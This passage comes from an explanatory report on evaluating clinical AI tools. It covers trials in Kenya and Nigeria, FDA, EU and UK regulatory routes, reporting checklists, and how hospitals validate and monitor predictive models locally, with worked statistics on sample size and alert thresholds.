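| Academic reviewers found an error (the same 59) | 63% | 48% |
| Plan lacked a drug the examining physician prescribed (660 patients) | 66% | 64% |
| Tests ordered for the 79 positive results for malaria, urinary infection or anemia | 19 | 20 |

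Only the academic reviewers saw a clear improvement. The examining physicians noticed slightly fewer missing medicines and care instructions in the revised plans, but also more tests that were unlikely to be useful. After the feedback, health workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, most of which would have been negative, but 27 more tests for anemia and 15 more for urinary infection. The additional tests found one more case of each condition.

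The feedback itself was part of the problem. The model recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the examining physician's and 35% would have moved it further away, while the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed 37% of the changes that brought the plans closer and 34% of those that moved them apart. They therefore did almost nothing to filter out the unhelpful advice, which is close to the case of the weaker model in the example above. (Another language model, GPT-5, classified the recommendations, so these shares are approximate.)

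Missing information explains only some of the bad advice. When the team gave the model the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms and examination, along with the health worker's original plan, its advice on tests improved. But it still recommended more than one change per patient that would have moved that plan away from the physician's.

### Why the choice of judge changes the result

Record reviewers can only assess what someone wrote down. For example, a health worker might see a patient with a cough and not ask about weight loss. The model then suggests adding a dose and a follow-up date, which makes the note more complete. A reviewer who has only that note will probably prefer the new version, but a physician who asks the patient about weight loss and suspects tuberculosis will consider both versions wrong.

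This is a risk in both Kenyan record reviews, but it is a less convincing explanation in Nigeria, where the academics could also read the examining physician's notes and the test results. The disagreement there seems to have been mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics gave this more credit than the examining physicians did.

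Either group could be right. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risk of stroke or heart attack. The examining physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else or was unlikely to take daily tablets. A 14-day follow-up like the one in Kenya would not show which group was right, because treating high blood pressure mostly prevents harm years later.

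Examining physicians are an imperfect standard. They ordered an anemia test for only 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to have anemia. Agreement with them therefore measures whether a health worker would act like a physician, which isn't always what the patient needs. Laboratory tests avoid this problem, but the study's tests covered only three conditions, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

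The three methods of judging also differ in how easily a language model can score well on them. A model can improve a note without anyone learning more about the patient, so record review will tend to give the most favorable result. Record review is still useful for finding omissions and unsafe prescriptions, but a hospital should expect care to improve less than the ratings of its records.

### The case for using these tools anyway

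Supporters can reasonably argue that even a small benefit would make AI Consult worthwhile. The model cost about 4 cents per patient. If the best estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, that comes to about $8 per failure avoided. Adjusted spending on antibiotics was also 15 cents lower per patient, though the team added this analysis after the trial. Neither figure includes the cost of building the tool, coaching staff or maintaining the software.

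The trial found no sign that the tool caused harm, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to it. With so few events, however, the trial could have missed a rare danger. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in each. In the earlier study, clinicians with AI spent about three minutes longer on a visit, so the effect on their time is uncertain.

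Some benefits may also have fallen outside the trial's main outcome. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, Njeri listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have gone home undiagnosed and not been counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to follow patients for longer.

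Agweyu and colleagues also note that Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so the tool might help more where care is worse. The Nigerian results are a reason for caution about that argument, because examining physicians found errors in 64% of the health workers' first plans and the feedback still hardly helped. However, the Nigerian health workers had less responsibility than the Kenyan clinicians, because they knew that a physician would treat every patient.

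The Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice. JMIR describes a Harvard- and Stanford-led study of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, but notes that such models still need prospective trials in clinical use. How much a better model would help depends on what limited the old one. In Nigeria, much of the advice was unhelpful, so improving it could help a lot. In Kenya, 92% of the advice in red alerts was already safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. A better model would make little difference there unless clinicians also acted on more of its advice.

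## What regulators and reporting standards require

Regulators did not require most of the trials described so far. In the United States, a company can usually sell a diagnostic AI tool after testing it on stored cases, and some tools that advise clinicians need no review. European law requires clinical evidence for more kinds of software, but rarely a randomized trial.

### Three routes to the US market

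US law treats software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, with some exceptions. The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar product is already being sold.

Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device it has chosen, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The evidence can be engineering tests alone or can include a study on stored scans.

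De Novo review is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The manufacturer must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls that the FDA writes for that type of device. The manufacturer of the retinopathy system IDx-DR used this route, supported by a trial of 900 people. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, competitors can use the device as a predicate.

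Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices and normally requires the manufacturer to supply clinical evidence for its own product. The 1998 mammography software was approved this way. In 2020 the FDA moved such software to the middle risk class, so manufacturers can use 510(k) clearance for newer versions, even though large studies in clinics had found no benefit from the older ones.

Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 2023, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Only 305 of the public summaries described how the manufacturer collected its data. The data were retrospective for 252 devices, prospective for 49 and both for four. Six summaries reported a randomized trial.

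The median study had 300 cases, and the median number of sites was four. If half of 300 patients have a disease and the software finds 95% of them, its true sensitivity is probably between 90% and 98%. That is precise enough for many purposes. The larger uncertainty is whether stored cases from four sites resemble the patients at a fifth. (The FDA's reviewers see more than the public summary, so a gap there doesn't prove that the manufacturer skipped a test.)

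Some manufacturers do no clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it reviewed relied only on similarity to a predicate, 68.6% had a retrospective clinical analysis and 8.6% had a formal trial.

Evidence can weaken along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first device of its kind finds 94% of fractures in a prospective study. A rival finds 91% on its own stored scans, and the FDA accepts it as equivalent. A third finds 88% on another set, and its maker names the second as its predicate. Each comparison may look reasonable, but the third device's detection rate is six points below that of the only device tested on newly arriving patients. The three sets of scans also differ, so nobody knows whether the software is worse or the scans were harder.

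### What the count of 1,357 devices could miss

Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. The abstract calls all 34 trials prospective, but the paper's table lists four as retrospective. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer, and nine reported any results for subgroups such as women or older patients.

Some of the 510(k) summaries in which the team looked for trial numbers were not available in full. The search could also miss several kinds of evidence:

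- Trials of De Novo and premarket approval devices, which have different public documents.
- Trials on registries other than ClinicalTrials.gov, and studies that nobody registered.
- Trials that began after authorization, such as MASAI, which tested Transpara about three years after the FDA first cleared it in 2018.

The 2.5% is therefore the share of devices whose public FDA documents lead to a registered trial. The paper goes too far when it concludes that the other 97.5% enter clinical use without one. It also lacks a comparison with non-AI devices, as the team acknowledges, so it can't show that AI devices have less evidence than other 510(k) devices.

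A trial with deaths as the endpoint would make little sense for some of the 1,357 devices. Software that removes noise from a scan or outlines organs before radiotherapy needs to be tested on how well it does that job. A better count would include only devices that influence a diagnosis or a treatment, though the share with outcome trials would probably still be small, since the team found only three.

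The paper also cites Epic's sepsis model to show the danger of weak FDA standards. But hospitals used that model without FDA clearance, so it is an example of software that escaped review.

### Recalls

A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, found that 6% of 950 AI devices had been recalled. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance. These early recalls suggest that some faults were present when the FDA cleared the devices, and that more testing might have found them.

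Product recall rates are a poor measure of the benchmark-to-deployment gap. A company recalls software when someone notices a definite fault, such as measurements attached to the wrong patient. If a program finds 80% of cancers instead of the 90% in its clearance study, no single case looks like a malfunction. The radiologist sees an unmarked scan, and the cancer may not be found for two years. Recall rates can therefore be low despite a large drop in accuracy, or high only because a company checks its products carefully.

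### Which FDA documents are binding

*FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the FDA's framework was built for products that stay the same after sale. The agency has tried to adapt that framework to AI mostly through guidance, which sets out the agency's current thinking but does not bind companies. The table shows the status of each text in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Legal force |
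|---|---|---|
| Device law and FDA regulations | In force | Binding |
| Guidance on change control plans | Final | Advice, but a company must follow the plan the FDA authorizes |
| Guidance on the AI device life cycle, January 2025 | Draft | None |
| Request for comment on real-world performance, September 2025 | Comment period over | None |
| Guidance on decision-support software, January 2026 | Final | Advice on how the FDA reads a binding law |
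| Discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Comment period over | None |

A predetermined change control plan lets a company update its software without a new application for each change. Congress authorized these plans in 2022. The FDA finalized its guidance on them in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three routes to market.

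In the three-part plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Suppose a retinopathy system rejects too many photographs from a cheap camera. The plan might allow the company to retrain the network on images from that camera and release the new version if sensitivity stays above 87% on 1,000 new photographs. If the company wants the system to detect glaucoma too, it needs a new submission.

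Such plans could help with distribution shift, because a company can respond to a new scanner in weeks. But the company usually tests the update on stored cases, so a plan may speed up changes without evidence of how they work in a clinic. Congress did close one loophole by letting competitors use only the version the FDA reviewed as a predicate, not one the company later changed under its plan.

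The draft life-cycle guidance of January 2025 is broader. Its 67 pages cover risk, data, the user interface and the documents a company should submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). An FDA agenda puts the final version on the "B-list" of guidance the agency will publish if resources allow.

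In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, but the request did not create any duty to monitor it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the request as a search for practical strategies.

### Decision support that escapes device review

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

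1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Mammography and polyp software fail the first condition. A program that reads a patient's notes, suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four. Sepsis alerts are less likely to meet the fourth, because a nurse responding to an emergency has little time to check how the software reached its score.

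Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, did not qualify for the exemption and counted as a device. The January 2026 guidance relaxed this. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for the exemption.

That change removes an odd incentive to pad a correct answer with worse alternatives. But it also makes the fourth condition more important, and clinicians who can review advice may still not be able to tell whether it is right. The health workers in Nigeria could read the language model's reasons, yet they accepted unhelpful suggestions almost as often as helpful ones.

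The exemption does not cover software for patients. How a consumer chatbot is regulated depends largely on what the company says it is for, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. People still ask chatbots whether to go to the emergency department, and companies do not have to show regulators evidence about the answers beforehand.

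In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive position on them. The FDA describes benchmarking and "clinical confirmation" before a device reaches patients, then monitoring in proportion to risk. This would address the main weakness of a benchmark, provided that clinical confirmation means a study with real users. For now, the FDA is only asking questions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.

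### The rise and fall of the federal "model card"

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another federal agency, has regulated prediction tools inside patient-record software through its certification program. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, and these requirements applied to the sepsis and readmission scores that often escape FDA review.

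The rule called for developers to disclose much of what a hospital needs to judge a benchmark score, such as results on external data and any studies of patient outcomes. But it did not require them to carry out external validation, and they could state that the information was not available. Even that would have helped a buyer by showing that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere.

ONC proposed removing the model cards as part of a wider deregulation that would have cut 34 of the program's 60 criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, cuts only 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removes both the model cards and the risk-management duties (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human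 Services*), so the old requirements apply for only a few more weeks.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, not just the model cards.

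Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards, and that some pointed out that hospital committees and purchasing teams were their main readers. The point about committees is the stronger argument, because whether a doctor opens a card during a night shift has little bearing on whether a committee used it when choosing the software. The other protections ONC mentions also leave a gap, since many of these tools are outside FDA review and a tool that missed sepsis equally often in every group of patients would not necessarily violate a rule against discrimination. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract, but a small hospital may have less power to insist on it.

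### Testing before sale or monitoring afterwards

There is a reasonable case for keeping requirements light before a product is sold. Trials are slow, and their results may not apply to another hospital or to the next version of the software. Delaying a tool that works harms patients, and small companies may not be able to afford a large trial. On this view, the FDA should check that a product is reasonably safe, let hospitals use it, and monitor how it performs.

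Monitoring after tools reach the market is the weak point, because few AI tools come with a plan for it. The FDA does receive reports of malfunctions and injuries, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, but these miss the same problems that recalls do. Companies also have little reason to pay for a trial after clearance if insurers already cover the product. Computer-aided mammography went through premarket approval, the most demanding route, but a large study in clinics still took nine years to appear, and one big enough to rule out the promised benefit took 17.

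Monitoring can work when it is required. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's non-approvals (22 of every 38). These figures became public only through a lawsuit over government records. WISeR concerns payment decisions rather than diagnoses, but a hospital could similarly record how often clinicians overrule a diagnostic tool.

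Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies provide evidence in three stages. Before clearance, companies would test the software on diverse stored data. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in normal clinical work. After clearance, they would run a trial at several centers with at least 2,000 people and patient outcomes as the endpoint.

The middle stage would be a clear improvement and would catch problems like the rejected photographs in Thailand. The last stage is too small for many tools. In the Taiwanese ECG trial, 4.3% of control patients died. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same control-group death rate, a trial would reliably detect a benefit only if the software roughly halved deaths. The Taiwanese trial found a reduction of about a sixth and needed almost 16,000 patients. A fixed minimum of 2,000 patients could produce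 many inconclusive trials, which companies might present as evidence that their products do no harm.

A better rule would depend on how quickly mistakes can be detected. Monitoring is a sensible substitute for a trial when staff can see an error at once, as when software outlines an organ in the wrong place, but a poor one in cancer screening, where a missed case may take years to appear and a hospital has no comparison group.

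### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and is binding. Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of whether clinical data show that the device is safe and performs as intended. EU guidance on software divides this into three questions:

1. Is the output linked to the patient's condition? (For example, do these changes in the retina indicate diabetic retinopathy?)
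2. Does the software calculate the output correctly and reliably?
3. Does the output give clinically useful results in the intended patients?

A score on stored images can largely answer the second question, and sometimes the third. The law requires new clinical investigations only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, with exceptions. Manufacturers of other software can use existing data or published studies. They can also use data from an equivalent device, but only if they have sufficient access to it, so relying on a competitor's product is harder than in the United States.

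Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death. An independent organization called a notified body must assess software in these classes. Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after sale, or justify not doing so. These requirements are stricter on paper than those for 510(k) clearance, but the result is harder for outsiders to check because the law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices.

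The AI Act will add duties. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, as is the case for most diagnostic software. The manufacturer must then manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy. The data must be representative of the intended patients and take account of the setting where people will use the system. This data requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to a direct rule on distribution shift.

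None of those high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- **August 2, 2028** applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, including medical devices. The earlier date was August 2027.
- **December 2, 2027** applies to uses that the AI Act lists itself. Most are outside medicine, but the list includes systems that triage emergency patients.

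In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed revising the device law to stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. Manufacturers therefore have a date to prepare for but cannot be sure which duties will apply by then.

### United Kingdom

Device rules in Great Britain date from 2002 and follow older EU law, which puts much software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers of devices in that class can declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to monitor their devices more closely after sale.

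The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still working out what to require of AI. Its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, lets selected companies work with the regulator on difficult questions, such as how to monitor software in use or deal with language models that invent facts. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission that can recommend new rules for AI in health care but cannot impose them.

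The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. Under its evidence standards, digital health tools need more evidence as their risk rises, including evidence that the claimed benefits appear in practice. Meeting the standards is not a legal condition for sale, but a company that ignores them may have trouble finding NHS buyers.

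NICE has also tried a compromise between testing first and monitoring later. In January 2025 it supported using four AI tools for finding fractures on X-rays while hospitals collect more evidence. In 2023 it had advised that AI for spotting suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays needed more research before routine use. This approach requires the most proof where the doubt is greatest, but it works only if hospitals collect the evidence.

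### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have written their own standards for reporting or appraising studies of medical AI. Some journals ask for a completed checklist when a team submits a paper. A company doesn't have to follow any of these standards to put a product on the market.

| Guideline | Year | What it covers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Studies that develop or test prediction models | Reporting |
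| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Quality, risk of bias and relevance of prediction models | Appraisal |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Reporting |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use of decision support with real patients | Reporting |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomized trials of AI | Reporting |

Several items in these checklists address errors described earlier. CONSORT-AI calls for researchers to state the software version and how they handled poor or missing inputs. A team that had left out a fifth of its photographs would have to disclose this under the second item. DECIDE-AI covers how clinicians used the system and whether they followed its advice, which a study of accuracy alone would leave out. PROBAST+AI, the successor to the checklist that Wynants and colleagues used to rate the Covid-19 models, helps readers judge whether a study's methods were sound, not just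 whether the paper describes them.

A complete report can still describe a weak study. A team could meet every item in STARD-AI with 300 stored scans from one hospital, as long as it disclosed this. The checklists also help only when a paper exists, and Abulibdeh and colleagues could link peer-reviewed publications to just 12 of the 1,357 devices. Their search would have missed some publications, but for many products a hospital has little information besides the FDA summary and what the company chooses to provide.

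## What hospitals check before and after they switch a tool on

Hospitals usually have to do their own testing to find out how a product performs on their patients. This testing, called local validation, uses the hospital's own patients and records. Most US hospitals with predictive tools report doing some local validation, largely by choice.

### What is required and what is voluntary

The federal duty that most directly covers hospitals' use of these tools concerns discrimination, and it does not require hospitals to show that a tool is accurate. Under a 2024 rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting discrimination, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The duty took effect in May 2025. The American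 College of Radiology reported that a reorganization of the health department and the removal of online guidance had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. A court has since struck down the parts of the rule that expanded the definition of sex discrimination (LeadingAge, 2026).

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which works with health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask before buying a tool how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample representative of where it will be used. After buying it, they should keep testing it, more often if it drives clinical decisions than if it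 helps with paperwork. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy, sample size or testing interval.

A certification followed in June 2026. It is also voluntary and open to hospitals that the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The Joint Commission certifies an organization's procedures, not the products it uses. William Walders of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that the designers had considered specifying who should sit on an AI committee, but dropped the idea because the chief operating officer of a small hospital may also handle repairs. This makes the certification easier for small hospitals to earn, but two certified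 hospitals may have tested the same tool very differently.

### How many hospitals test their tools

A study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that 65% of the more than 2,400 US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test, probably because building and testing models take similar skills.

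Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey and its 2024 successor. They found that the share of hospitals testing for accuracy was 80% in 2023 and 82% in 2024. These figures are much higher than Nong's, but they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. In 2023, 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, which is close to Nong's results. The table gives the 2024 shares on this stricter count.

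| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Using the leading brand of record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

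Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems but went from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The gap grew from 22 to 35 percentage points.

Only about 3% of hospitals said they had not tested any of their models for accuracy, but another 15% answered "don't know". The chief information officer, the person most likely to know, typically answered for the hospital.

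The survey probably overstates how much testing hospitals do. About half responded, and they could count tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a rural hospital could include a test done at its parent's main campus. The survey has no data on how many patients the tests covered or on their results.

Newer figures cover adoption but not testing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and 69% used predictive AI. The most common use was software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation.

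### A sound local procedure

A hospital should first write down which decision the tool is meant to change, who will get the output, what they will do in response and how soon. It should count a sepsis alert meant to speed up antibiotics, for example, only if the alert arrives before a doctor has ordered them.

The next step is a retrospective test on the hospital's own records, using only information available at the time of each prediction. This takes relatively few resources and can rule out a tool that plainly doesn't suit the hospital's patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends running such a test on representative local data before launch, then adjusting the threshold where needed.

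Hospitals then run a silent trial on live data, which can take a long time. Diagnostic Imaging describes a group that assessed 13 triage models from one vendor on 88,645 exams over two years to judge what each would add to radiologists' work. Such a trial cannot show how a model will perform once physicians act on its predictions, a limitation that *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions* acknowledges in its own design.

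Hospitals can use figures from the silent trial to set the alert threshold, which should depend on how many alerts staff can handle. Suppose a hospital has 100 encounters a day, three of them with the condition, and its nurses can assess 12 flagged patients a day.

| Threshold | Flags a day | True cases flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | True cases nurses reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 2.4 | 80% | 10% | 1.2 |
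| Medium | 12 | 1.8 | 60% | 15% | 1.8 |
| High | 5 | 1.2 | 40% | 24% | 1.2 |

The low threshold has the best sensitivity, but the nurses get to only half of the alerts, so they reach no more true cases than with the high threshold. If they always answered the highest-scoring alerts first, they would reach as many true cases with the low threshold as with the medium one, but would still leave 12 alerts a day unanswered.

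The hospital can then release the tool in stages. A team at the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into use, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Each one starts with a limited rollout to check that the right images reach the software and that results come back quickly enough (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). Volunteer radiologists then try it in their normal work. If it proves safe and useful, the team releases it to everyone, typically starting at one site.

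At Mayo, automated alerts report crashes each day, staff review usage and changes in the data each week, and users give feedback in a yearly review. The weekly count of runs fell to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve fibers in the brain, had stopped receiving images because someone had changed the description attached to the scans. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images after a change in the computer systems. The team repaired the first but retired the second because another model already did the same job.

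An accuracy test would have missed both failures, because both algorithms would still have worked on any image that reached them. Any hospital could easily count how often an algorithm runs, but wrong outputs are harder to find. Mayo mostly relies on users to report them, though for three algorithms it also keeps the outlines that staff have corrected. Mayo released its first algorithm in 2019 but didn't begin serious monitoring until 2024, so even a well-resourced hospital can take years to set this up.

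The last step is to set a rule for withdrawing the tool. The hospital should do this before launch, while nobody is attached to the tool. For example, it might suspend the tool if a key input is missing for more than 5% of patients, or if fewer than one alert in ten is correct for two months running. It might also name the person who can switch the tool off. The American College of Radiology has adopted a practice parameter (a professional standard) for imaging AI that includes such "stop rules", along with an inventory of tools, local acceptance testing and monitoring for drift (ACR, 2026). The college also offers ARCH-AI recognition, which AHRA says goes to organizations that attest to having these controls. The recognition therefore relies on self-reporting.

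### How many patients a test needs

To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / *d*²

patients who have the condition. For a sensitivity of 60% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369. If 3% of encounters involve the condition, the hospital must study some 12,300 encounters to find that many cases.

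The hospital with 100 encounters a day would reach that number in about four months, but a small hospital with 2,000 encounters a year would need six years. After one year, the small hospital would have about 60 cases, and if it measured a sensitivity of 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. It could use six years of old records instead, but some of those would reflect laboratory tests, staff and treatments it no longer has.

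Checking for bias takes even more data. To measure sensitivity as precisely in a group that makes up a tenth of patients and has the condition at the same rate, a hospital needs 123,000 encounters, more than three years' worth even for the larger hospital. A hospital may therefore honestly report finding no bias even though its test could not have detected a large difference.

Small hospitals can still measure some things well without confirmed diagnoses. In three months, the hospital with 2,000 encounters a year would have 500. If the tool flagged 12% of them, the hospital would know its alert rate to within about 3 percentage points. It would also learn whether inputs were missing and whether staff responded to alerts. These checks would catch failures like the two at Mayo.

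### What pooled data can add

Ten such hospitals using the same version at the same threshold would together collect 369 cases in about seven months. But pooling their results can hide a failure at one hospital. If sensitivity is 65% at nine hospitals and 15% at the tenth, where laboratory results arrive late, the pooled sensitivity is still 60%.

ACR runs a registry of this kind, called Assess-AI, for 12 uses of imaging AI, including detecting bleeding in the brain and collapsed lung. Participating sites send the software's results and radiologists' reports with patients' identities removed. Commercial language models extract the findings from the reports because, according to ACR, no one has labeled the images separately. The registry compares these findings with the software's results. Each site can compare its agreement rate with national figures for the same use and look up the cases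 where the software and radiologist disagreed.

Agreement with radiologists' reports can overstate a tool's accuracy, because radiologists miss some of the same cases. Suppose 50 patients have a brain bleed and the software finds 45. Radiologists report those 45 and two of the other five, and everyone misses the last three. The registry counts 47 bleeds and calculates a sensitivity of 96% (45/47), but the true figure is 90% (45/50). Radiologists who see the software's result before writing their reports may also adopt its mistakes, which would then count as agreement. The registry is therefore better for detecting changes in performance than for measuring accuracy. If agreement at one site drops after the site installs a new scanner, something has probably gone wrong, even if neither the old figure nor the new one was quite right.

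Assurance laboratories, independent centers that would test products for many hospitals, could spare small hospitals much of the work of measuring sensitivity. Their tests would have the usual limits of external validation, and a hospital could not learn from them whether its own data feed worked or whether its nurses answered the alerts.

### When a successful alert looks like a failing model

Monitoring can also mislead a hospital that has plenty of data, because when staff act on an alert and prevent the predicted event, the alert counts as a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 70 of the 100. After launch, staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of those 70 deteriorations.

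| | Silent trial | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 70 of 150 | 35 of 150 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 850 | 30 of 850 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 100 | 65 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 54% |
| PPV | 47% | 23% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Every measure of the model's performance gets worse, although the model has not changed and 35 patients have avoided harm. If treatment always worked, the measured sensitivity would be zero.

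*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation of this effect with a published model based on patient records. The researchers assumed that some flagged patients would receive an extra treatment, which would sometimes prevent the bad outcome. AUROC fell further when clinicians treated more often and when the treatment worked better. The researchers warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning an effective model.

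In the second row of the example's table, the number of unflagged patients who deteriorated stayed at 30. It would have risen if the model had become worse at finding patients who would deteriorate, which suggests that the alert was working. This evidence is not conclusive, because a sicker mix of patients would raise the number even if the model were as good as before, and a milder mix could hide a real decline.

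This misreading can harm patients if the hospital retrains the model on records from after launch. The new model would estimate a 23% risk for patients like the 150, when their risk without the extra treatment is 47%. If the hospital alerts staff only above 30%, the alerts for these patients would stop, staff would no longer give the extra treatment, and the 35 deteriorations would no longer be prevented.

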